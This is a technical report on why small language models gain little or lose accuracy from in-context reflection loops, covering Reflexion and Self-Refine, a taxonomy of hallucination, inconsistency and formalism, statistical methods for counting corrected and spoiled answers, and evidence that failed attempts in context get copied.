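# Why small language models fail to improve through in-context reflection: hallucination, inconsistency and formalism

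## How in-context reflection works and the three ways it fails

In-context reflection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program shows the model its own earlier attempts, how they turned out and what the model wrote about them at the time, then asks it to try again. The method needs no training data, which makes it attractive for small models that run on a single computer. With those models, it often doesn't help and sometimes makes the answers worse. "Small" here means about 10 billion parameters or fewer, though researchers draw the line in different places. Kim's *SIEVE* applies "small language model" to systems of up to 31 billion.

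### Weights and context

Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters and its context. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, which training adjusts. The context is all the text the model is working from: the instructions, any record of earlier attempts, and the answer so far. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes an OECD definition under which parameters change while developers build a model and usually stay fixed once they deploy it.

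A model with fixed weights can still behave differently from one round to the next, because the context differs. When the context contains examples or results and the model's answers improve accordingly, researchers speak of in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out an exact sense in which this resembles training. Current language models mostly consist of stacked blocks, and each block has two stages. An attention layer mixes information from the context into the model's representation of the current token, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Call the attention output $A(x)$ for a token $x$ on its own and $A(C,x)$ for the same token with context $C$ before it, and let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. In the simplest case, a single block without the shortcut connections of real models, one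 can delete the context and get the same output by adding this to $W$:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W(A(C,x)-A(x))$, which is exactly the part lost when the context is removed. The model never computes this update or changes its stored weights. The equivalent change differs for every token and disappears when the context is removed.

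Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to current model designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* and tested it on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They prompted the models to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then replaced the prompt with a change to the weights, recomputed for each token. The patched models gave nearly the same output probabilities as the original models did with the prompt.

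The equivalence holds for any text, true or false, so a wrong lesson in the context also changes the computation. There is no mathematical guarantee that the change is an improvement. What a model writes in round 6 can affect round 7 only if it is included in the round 7 prompt.

### One pass through the loop

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern that later studies still copy and test against. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four parts. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model, also a language model, reads the attempt and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. A memory stores these reflections, and the harness, the program that assembles the prompts and runs the actions, adds them to the actor's prompt before the next attempt. The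 cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. The memory usually keeps only one to three reflections because the context has limited room.

In one of their transcripts, a GPT-3 model, much larger than a small language model, had to examine a mug with a desk lamp in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores by typing commands. On the first trial, the agent went to desk 1, where the simulator listed both a lamp and a mug, and took the mug. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, but wrote that it had found one and twice tried to use it. Nothing happened, and the trial failed. In its reflection afterwards, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. On the second trial, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

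In its reflection, the agent had also blamed its search order, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That diagnosis looks wrong, because the agent again took the mug first in the successful trial. It seems to have succeeded because it had written down one true fact from the record and could use it in the next attempt.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model in three roles. The model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comment, for at most four rounds. In one example, it writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, comments that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would do, then rewrites the function to use the formula. Each new prompt includes all the earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. However, *Contextual Drag* reports that failed attempts in the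 context bias later answers toward similar errors.

Reflexion and Self-Refine differ most in where their information comes from. *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a sequence of a question *q*, an answer *a*, feedback *f* from the environment, a reflection *r*, and a revised answer *â*. In Reflexion's question-answering tests, *f* came from comparing the answer with the correct one. Self-Refine has no *f*, because what Madaan and colleagues call feedback is the model's own comment, which is *r* in this notation.

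External feedback is information about an attempt that comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a payoff or a checker's verdict. Without it, the model has only the question and its own text, so it can improve only if it notices something on rereading that it missed while writing. When ChatGPT had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, Self-Refine raised its score from 44 to 67, presumably because a missing word is easy to spot in a finished sentence. On mathematics problems, the same procedure raised its score only from 74.8% to 75.0%, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gains in mathematics rose above five points.

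Programming falls somewhere between the two. In Reflexion's coding experiments, GPT-4 wrote its own unit tests, which could be faulty, but a computer ran them, and the results gave the model new information. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with tests and written reflection, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Shinn and colleagues explain the drop to 52% by saying that the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right, so it had to keep editing and broke working code. The highest and lowest scores each differ from the 60% baseline by only four problems, so the results suggest, but don't establish, that reflection needs new information, such as test results, to help.

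All of these were large models. Yan, Lin and colleagues found in *Entrospect* that Self-Refine does not reliably improve answers from models with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

### Three links that can break

An invented example makes it easier to see where such a loop goes wrong. A model of 7 billion parameters plays a game with three buttons, A, B and C. Each round it presses one button and receives a payoff, which can vary from press to press, and its instructions are to collect as many points as possible. Before every round it sees all the payoffs so far and everything it wrote in earlier rounds. It then writes a short reflection and names a button. After six rounds the position is this:

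| Button | Payoffs so far | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| B | 5, 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 1, from a single press |

The harness supplies the payoffs, and the model has to work out the averages. A sound reflection would be "B averages 4.5 and A averages 2. C has had only one try." The model could then reasonably press B, or press C if it had added that one press is too little to judge a button by. The choice of button alone therefore does not show whether the reflection worked. That depends on whether the reasoning fits the record, the output follows from the reasoning, and the reflection guides later behaviour.

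Hallucination breaks the link from record to reasoning. The model states inputs, events or facts that are false or not in the record, as in "C paid 6 last time, so I should press C" when C paid 1. If the model then presses C, the action follows from the reasoning and is wrong because the reasoning is. The agent that wrote about a lamp on desk 2 made the same kind of error. The term is generally used more broadly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to any false statement, including citations to works that do not exist. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) runs a Reflexion loop on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and restricts the term to facts or details absent from the supplied context, with a separate category for errors of deduction and arithmetic. A wrong average, such as "A averages 3", could fit either category. It counts as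 hallucination here because it is false about the record, but it should be marked separately in the log because a calculator would fix it.

In a loop, a false statement can persist into later rounds. *Honest Lying* (2026) uses the term "memory confabulation" for when an agent writes a confident but false account of a task, stores it, and acts on it in later trials despite evidence to the contrary. In the button game, the next round's prompt would contain the model's statement of the invented 6 near the true payoff of 1. The word "record" is best reserved for what the harness logged, because the model's past reflections are evidence only of what the model wrote.

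In an inconsistency failure, the model's final answer or action differs from the one its stated reasoning supports. The reasoning itself may be flawless. For example, the model writes "B has the highest average, 4.5, so B is the best choice" and then answers A. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents, calls this "action mismatch", and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, calls it "think–answer mismatch". "Inconsistent" can also describe a model that gives different answers when asked the same question twice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this sense too. The survey treats separately the case where the written reasoning does not reflect the computation inside the model. In that case, the answer can still follow from the written reasoning, even if that reasoning had little to do with producing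 it.

Formalism here means going through the motions of reflection. The text looks like self-examination but contains nothing specific to the case: "I should review my past choices carefully, learn from my mistakes and make a better decision this time." That sentence would fit any round of any game. Li and colleagues expect a reflection to check the failed solution, locate the error and its likely cause, and set out a plan for correcting it, and the sentence does none of these things. Formalism breaks the link between reflection and later behaviour because the text gives the model nothing to act on in later rounds.

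Vague comments can still help a large model, so vagueness alone is not enough to diagnose formalism. In a Self-Refine experiment on rewriting texts to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. A model can also write a specific lesson and then fail to use it in later rounds. This breaks the same link between reflection and later attempts, but the lesson isn't empty, so calling this failure formalism would suggest the wrong fix.

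Zhou's experiment shows that reflections can be well-formed but lack substance. The software required Qwen3-8B to classify each failure as one of five error types and add a rule for correcting it. The entries were always well-formed, but 96 of 100 first diagnoses blamed the formatting of the answer. In 58 cases the model then repeated the same formatting error through all its permitted trials. On one question, the model blamed formatting twice and answered correctly only after noticing, on its last trial, that it had been looking in the wrong passage. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight models trained to reason at length and found a milder pattern on mathematics, where their reflections mostly confirmed the answer they already had. However, those reflections occur within a single answer, and confirming a correct answer is not a fault.

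Hallucination, inconsistency and formalism are a working classification, not an established one, and it is useful because each failure has to be looked for in a different place. The nearest published scheme, from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), has two parts: an "observation-belief gap" between the true state of the game and what the model has inferred about it, and a "belief-action gap" between what the model has inferred and what it does. The first roughly corresponds to hallucination and the second to inconsistency. The paper studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all above the small range, in games of incomplete information. In one game, which closely resembles the button game, the prompt lists every past action and payoff, and the model chooses the next move. Nothing in the scheme corresponds to formalism, because the models in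 that game answered with a single letter and wrote no reflections.

Sobotka and colleagues also measured beliefs inside the model rather than in its written reasoning. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to decode the hidden state of the game from the model's internal activity, and compared the results with what the model said when asked. In four of five comparisons, the decoded estimate was more accurate than the verbal one. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. If small models behave the same way, a model that writes "C paid 6" may still internally represent something closer to the true payoff. Hallucination, as defined above, is a mismatch between the reflection and the log, so someone with both texts can find it without examining the model's internal activity.

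## Measuring whether reflection helped, and at what model size

Before looking for the reason reflection fails, it helps to know whether it changed any answers, and whether it made them better or worse. The change in accuracy is a poor guide by itself. A loop that changes nothing and a loop that corrects ten answers but ruins ten others both leave accuracy unchanged, and they need different fixes.

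### Corrected and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, reflects on each answer and answers again. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and $d$ the share of right first answers that it spoils. Afterwards the share of right answers is $p(1-d)+(1-p)c$. Subtracting $p$ gives the net change:

$$\text{net change} = (1-p)\,c - p\,d$$

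If a model first answers 60% of questions correctly ($p=0.6$), reflection might then correct 15% of its wrong answers ($c=0.15$) and change 12% of its right answers to wrong ones ($d=0.12$). Out of 1,000 questions, the model starts with 600 right and 400 wrong. It corrects 60 and spoils 72, so it finishes with 588 right, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy falls even though the correction rate is higher than the spoiling rate, because the model starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

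Reflection pays when $(1-p)c > pd$. Dividing both sides by $(1-p)d$ gives the break-even condition:

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.6$ the right-hand side is 1.5, but the model in the example has a ratio of only 1.25. At $p=0.9$ it would need a ratio of 9, while at $p=0.3$ a ratio of 0.43 would be enough. The same loop can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. A weak model also needs a lower ratio than a strong one on the same questions, so if a small model loses accuracy by reflecting, its low starting accuracy doesn't explain the loss.

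Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same formula and extend it to loops that revise only some answers. Say the harness asks for a revision only when the model's confidence is low, and that this catches a share $t$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones. If $c$ and $d$ stay the same among the answers it catches, the net change becomes $(1-p)tc - pfd$. With $t=0.8$ and $f=0.4$, the losing loop above gains 1.9 points. So a model with even a rough idea of which answers are wrong could make a bad loop pay. (Whether small models have such an idea is another matter, and the evidence below is discouraging.)

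Counting corrections and spoiled answers separately for each round can show whether reflection helped early on, even if the gain has disappeared by the last round. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, did this for up to five rounds with five models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models wrote free-form answers, most corrections came in the first round or two, and later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When the models chose from a list of options, they seldom changed their answers. Accuracy mostly levelled off after one or two rounds at every size.

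### What to compare the loop with

If an experiment uses the correct answer to end the loop as soon as the model is right, the model can never change a right answer to a wrong one, so $d$ is zero and the net change can't be negative. Even guessing would then look like learning. On questions with four options, a model that swapped each wrong answer for another option at random would correct a third of them, which would add 13 points to its accuracy at $p=0.6$.

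*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared self-correction with and without the correct answer to decide when to stop. The models it tested are now old, and none is small. With the correct answer, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. When the model had to decide for itself, it fell to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Reflexion's question-answering results also relied on a comparison with the correct answer, so they don't show that a model can improve without it.

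A test of reflection can fairly use an outside signal, such as a unit test or a payoff, if the loop will also have that signal in real use. Giving the loop the correct answer to an exam question is unfair, because anyone who already has the answer doesn't need the model.

A reflection loop also uses more compute than a single answer. One cycle of attempt, reflection and new attempt takes three calls to the model, so a fair comparison is a majority vote over three independent answers. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a related method, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, the method scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single response and 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses. Matching the number of tokens is a stricter test than matching the number of calls, because each later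 prompt in a reflection loop includes the earlier text.

Fresh attempts help even more where a checker can recognise success. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B solved an average of 42% of one set of computer tasks in a single attempt. Given 32 independent attempts, with no reflection or memory of earlier tries, it solved 85% of the tasks at least once. If a reflection loop is scored by the share of tasks solved within ten trials, that share will therefore rise with each trial even if the model learns nothing from the earlier ones.

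The best way to isolate the effect of reflection is to compare it with a plain retry, in which the model gets the same feedback and earlier attempts but writes no reflection. In Reflexion's Rust experiment, which came close to this comparison, GPT-4 did better with test results and written reflection than with test results alone.

For a fair comparison, the first prompt also has to be as good as the later ones. Huang and colleagues attributed Self-Refine's large gain on the sentence-writing task to later prompts that described the task more fully than the first one did. The gain had seemed to come from ChatGPT noticing missing words when it reread its draft. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and Self-Refine then lowered the score to 75.1.

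The last control is statistical. Because the same questions appear before and after, only those whose result changed bear on the difference. If reflection had no net effect, a changed result would be as likely to be a correction as a spoiled answer. McNemar's test uses this fact. With $b$ corrections and $s$ spoiled answers, one computes

$$z = \frac{b-s}{\sqrt{b+s}}$$

and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. In the example above, 60 corrections and 72 spoiled answers give $z=-1.04$, so 1,000 questions can't establish a loss of 1.2 points. At those rates it would take about 3,500. Someone who ignored the pairing and compared the two accuracies as unrelated samples would need nearly four times as many again.

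This method needs a small change for games, because the outcome is a total payoff rather than a right or wrong answer. One can fix in advance the payoff for each press of each button, play the same games with and without reflection, and test the differences in total payoff. If reflection adds 1.5 points on average over 40 games and the differences have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 0.95, and the gain could still be due to chance. The unit of analysis is the whole game, because rounds within a game share a history and treating them as independent makes weak evidence look strong.

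### Changed answers and repaired formats

All of this assumes that the harness can extract the model's answers, but often it can't, because the model runs out of tokens before it reaches the answer or copies a placeholder such as "&lt;answer&gt;" instead of filling it in. Most scoring programs count an unreadable answer as wrong, so they record a correction if the model gives the same answer in readable form in round two.

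Chen and colleagues measured how much of the apparent effect of self-revision comes from this. They ran Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 billion on various tests, all with long reasoning mode switched off. After each model answered, they asked it up to twice to review its reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep its answer, without giving it outside feedback. The total change splits exactly into three parts. The first counts questions where both answers were readable and the model went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The second counts right answers that replaced unreadable ones, and the third counts right answers lost because the revision was unreadable. The table shows some of their 29 combinations of model and test, and its last column combines the second and third parts.

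| Model and test | Total change (points) | From changed answers | From readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, ARC (school science) | −4.0 | −4.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, MMLU (academic subjects) | +2.0 | −2.3 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, GSM8K | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA (short factual answers) | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
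| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |

The 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose by eight points, which looks like success, but the answers that could be compared got slightly worse.

The wording of the prompt can determine whether the total change is a gain or a loss. With an earlier set of prompts, which made revisions run long and get cut off, the same 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points on MMLU. Nearly all of the difference between that loss and the gain of 8.0 points came from how many answers were readable. An older method told the model to put its final answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses to mark headings. Under that method, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K fell from 89.5% to 88.2%, although accuracy among its readable answers rose by half a point.

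A comparison restricted to readable pairs would miss any case where a model's first answer was cut off and reflection changed the answer itself as well as its format. To check for this, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the models had already written and forced them to finish it with a valid option letter or number. In the combinations with the most unreadable first answers, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect from changed answers. On MMLU, however, the 9-billion-parameter model kept a gain of 5.3 points and the 4-billion-parameter model kept 4.8. Some of that may be real improvement, but the experiment can't settle this because forcing an answer is also a new request to the model.

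A quicker check is to ask for the answer again without asking the model to rethink it. For the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, adding "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unfinished first attempts recovered the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for the full two-round revision. This check takes an afternoon at most and is worth running before reading any reflections.

When only readable answers are counted, the models fall into two groups. The models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed 4.5% to 19.9% of their answers, with a net loss of 2.3 to 5.3 points in five of six combinations. Each combination had 300 questions, so a 2.3-point loss is only about seven questions, and the repeated losses are stronger evidence than any single figure. The models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed hardly any answers outside code and TriviaQA. Both groups fail to improve,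 the smallest models because $d$ is too high and the larger ones because $c$ and $d$ are both close to zero.

In a statistical model of the individual questions, the odds of spoiling an answer were 21 times higher for the two smallest models than for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter ones, with a very small p-value. But the comparison involves only four models, which can be split into two pairs in just three ways, so a test that treats each model as a single observation can't give a p-value below one in three. Chen and colleagues report both figures and interpret the result as a clear difference between these particular models, not as a law about model size.

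Revising only the doubtful answers didn't help either group much. For the two smallest models, none of five confidence measures separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to make even a one-point gain likely. For the larger models, there was almost nothing to select from. The only promising combination was the 9-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, where a rule fixed in advance gained half a point on held-out test questions.

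### Self-Refine below 10 billion parameters

Yan and colleagues found that reflection made results worse at model sizes where Chen and colleagues mostly found little change. Yan's team tested Self-Refine on four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision, using 600 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Direct" means asking only for the answer, "step by step" means telling the model, in a single request, to reason first, and Entrospect is the team's redesign of Self-Refine.

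| Model | Direct | Step by step | Self-Refine | Entrospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.2 | 83.8 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 73.7 | 44.3 | 80.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | 55.0 | 65.8 | 56.8 | 69.7 |

Self-Refine did worse than step-by-step prompting with all four models, and worse than a direct request with three of them. On a second task, judging whether an answer contained invented facts, it made little difference.

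The prompts may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Self-Refine has the model look for deficiencies and then revise its answer to fix them, whereas the prompt in *The Calibration Floor* allows it to leave the answer unchanged. A small model that has to produce criticisms will produce some even when the answer has no deficiencies.

Entrospect keeps the same cycle and changes two things. The model writes its criticisms as a list of separate suggestions, and the harness applies only one of them. It picks the suggestion $f$ that most reduces the model's uncertainty about the revised answer $A'$, given the question $Q$ and the current answer $A$:

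$$I(f) = H(A' \mid Q, A) - H(A' \mid Q, A, f)$$

$H$ is the model's uncertainty, which the harness estimates from the model's token probabilities. The loop also stops as soon as two successive answers have nearly the same meaning. When the loop ran for a fixed five rounds instead, accuracy on the maths problems was 1.8 to 8.9 points lower, which fits the finding that late rounds mostly make answers worse.

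Entrospect's headline gain is 36.2 points over Self-Refine, from 44.3% to 80.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, but Self-Refine had damaged the model's answers. The gain over step-by-step prompting is 6.8 points for Llama, 3.9 for GLM-4 and 2.2 for Qwen 7B. Entrospect came out ahead with all four models, but the comparison doesn't include a vote over fresh answers with the same computing budget, and it doesn't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones. Some of the scores suggest that unreadable answers matter. With step-by-step prompting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 75% of the easiest problems right and 98% of those one level harder, which looks more like a formatting problem than a pattern of reasoning. The same model scored 0 with Self-Refine on 100 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Those questions normally come with four options, so guessing would get about 25 right.

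Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the selection rule also has a weakness, which is that it measures how confident the model is rather than whether it is right. In the button game, "B averages 4.5, so press B" would make the next answer much more certain than "review your choices carefully" would, and the rule would correctly select it. But "C paid 6 last time" could also be selected for making the model more certain of C, even if C is the worse choice.

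### Whether size is the cause

Results from larger models only partly support the idea that small models are too weak to reflect. In *The Calibration Floor*, going from 2 to 4 billion parameters removed most of the harm from reflection but added little benefit. Chen and colleagues also ran the procedure on two far larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Scores rose by 8 to 27.5 points in all five combinations, but the net contribution of changed answers was zero each time. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so this is weak evidence about the models' reasoning, but it does suggest that more parameters alone aren't enough to make models correct their answers when they reread them.

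Model size does seem to affect the ability to recognise a right answer. Suvarna and colleagues compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of it trained further for terminal work, with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them at a time. The models had to configure systems, repair code and process data by typing commands. All three failed mostly by repeating steps, breaking explicit instructions or checking their work too weakly, but the small models did so more often.

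On the easier of two task sets, Tmax-9B trailed GLM-5.2 by 17.7 points with a single attempt per task, but by only 8.0 points when one success in 32 attempts was enough. Judging which attempts had succeeded was harder. For each task, each model read the logs of the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and scored how likely each attempt was to have succeeded. Picking at random would have found a successful attempt 42.0% of the time, and perfect judgement 85.0%. Picking by Qwen3.5-9B's scores found one 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Tmax-9B's and 64.6% for GLM-5.2's. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded.

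Suvarna and colleagues didn't test reflection, but their work relates fairly directly to the formula. A model that can't tell a good attempt from a bad one has no sound basis for deciding which answers to keep, which would lower $c$ and raise $d$. Large models also have this problem. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave two families of frontier models 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Eight samples contained a correct answer far more often than the model could identify it.

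The harness can affect scores as much as model size does. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 43.1% on the easier terminal tasks in one harness and 25.0% in another. GLM-5.2 did best in the harness where Tmax-9B did worst. Comparing model sizes in a single harness can therefore partly measure how well each model suits that harness.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) found in *Illusions of reflection* that large models reflected poorly. They tested eight models then at or near the frontier, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. (For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) The items had to be valid and clear, and they could not copy the existing test.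 Three language models judged them. The model then explained why its rejected items had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again.

Of 567 second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure, especially copying, made up most of the total, so 75% would have matched even if the repeated failures had been random draws from that mix. The excess over chance is real but only about 11 points. The 85% also leaves out the many second attempts that succeeded.

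The average share of acceptable items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. A rise was almost certain because the models retried only the rejected items and so could not spoil a good one. It is fairer to compare the success rates of first and second attempts. The published averages imply that second attempts succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with 23% for first attempts. That is close to what fresh tries would give. A plain retry without reflection did about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection. The third, in which the model explained its error, had a small advantage, but it was not significant for six of the eight models when tested individually.

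But the average combines two versions of the task that had different results. When the models had to invent items, second attempts succeeded about 13% of the time, no better than the 17% for first attempts. When they had to find existing trick questions outside the test, the success rate rose from 29% to about 44%. Being told that a particular riddle is off limits probably helps more with picking another known riddle than with inventing one.

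Reflection helped more clearly in *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, a chemistry study in which Tan, Tsang and Qian gave agents a memory of written reflections and had them search for new stable materials. They used Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-122B on 30 chemical systems, with eight episodes for each. With reflection, the smaller model found 4.6 more new stable materials per episode and the larger one 6.5 more. Results also improved from one episode to the next, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that the memory, not chance, produced the gain.

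However, the agents searched more deeply among compounds already close to stability and covered fewer combinations of elements, which could hurt results where good candidates are scattered. The agent also sometimes failed to follow its own reflections. The model had 30 billion parameters, three times the upper limit for a small model in this report, so the result doesn't show that a model with 7 billion would benefit.

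The materials study differs from the others in its feedback and task as well as its model size. Its agents worked in *MADE* (2026), a simulated laboratory that returns a formation energy, a measure related to a compound's stability, after each proposal. The agent therefore learns how good a candidate was, not merely that it failed. Memory is also more useful here, because a family of compounds that looked promising in one episode is still promising in the next, whereas the solution to one maths problem helps little with the following one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, likewise found that self-correction works with reliable external feedback, or after large-scale training for it.

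Size may still have contributed. The 122-billion-parameter model gained more than the 30-billion one, but they come from different generations of Qwen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. None of these studies varied size and feedback independently on one task. Someone with a failing reflection loop can do this on a small scale by running their model and a larger one from the same generation in the same harness, each with and without the outside feedback. Size is a plausible cause if only the larger model gains when both have feedback. If neither gains, switching to a larger model is unlikely to help.

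The button game is more like materials discovery than a maths exam, because every press returns a payoff and what the model learns about button B in round 2 still holds in round 7. If a 7-billion-parameter model gains nothing from reflection in this game, the cause can't be missing feedback, so it must be how the model uses the record in its prompt.

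## Testing whether earlier attempts in the context cause repetition

A record of earlier attempts can mislead a language model even without an error in reasoning, because the model is more likely to write text that is already in its context, whether or not that text was any good. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model keeps pressing A although B gives a higher reward. The cause may be bad reflections, or it may just be that the prompt contains "I press A" three times. The log looks the same either way, but better reflections would help only in the first case, so this copying effect is worth ruling out before reading any reflections.

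### How a failed attempt raises its own probability

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models acted as office assistants by writing tool calls, which are short commands such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. Gumaan broke each correct call in a fixed way, for instance by changing the tool's name to `find_contacts`, and compared the probability of the broken call before and after the call and its error message were added to the transcript.

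Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the failed action, $o$ the error message, and $\pi(a \mid C)$ the probability that the model writes $a$ in context $C$. The corrective gain of the record is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

A positive $G$ means that the record made the failed action less likely, as intended. Logarithms are natural, with values in nats.

The record puts the text of the action into the context and also reports that the action failed. To separate these two influences, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation $o_0$, which acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. The change then splits exactly into a copying term and a meaning term:

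$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

In the button game, a model might give A a probability of 0.20 at first, 0.40 after the neutral line "A recorded", and 0.45 after "A paid 1, a poor result". The copying term is then $\ln(0.40/0.20)=0.69$, the meaning term is $\ln(0.45/0.40)=0.12$, and $G$ is −0.81. If the model used the bad result properly, the meaning term would be negative and larger in magnitude than the copying term.

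Gumaan found a negative $G$ for all six models. $G$ averaged −17.4 nats per call, or −1.03 per token, which multiplies the probability of each token by about 2.8. The copying term made up 83% of the total. When Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, the failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

With greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate varied widely between model families. It was 43%, 41% and 27% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and zero for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B. Copying became more likely in all six models, but in some of them another continuation was still more probable.

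Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the correct call shares most of its text with the broken one. But the correct call gained only 4.3 nats on average, so the gap between the two shifted by 13.1 nats in favor of the broken call.

Cutting the error message to a bare category name made no measurable difference to how likely the model was to repeat the failed call, and neither did adding a hint that named the right argument. Quoting the failed call inside the message made repetition 0.7 nats more likely, and a second identical failure added another 3.3 nats. Most of the effect disappeared when the transcript contained a different failed call instead, so the model was mainly copying the exact text of the failed call.

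Gumaan repeated the measurement with three of the models on program repair, where the actions were whole Python functions and the error messages came from the Python interpreter. $G$ was again about −1 nat per token. The meaning term was slightly negative this time, so the error messages pushed the models away from the faulty code, but copying was typically about 61 times stronger.

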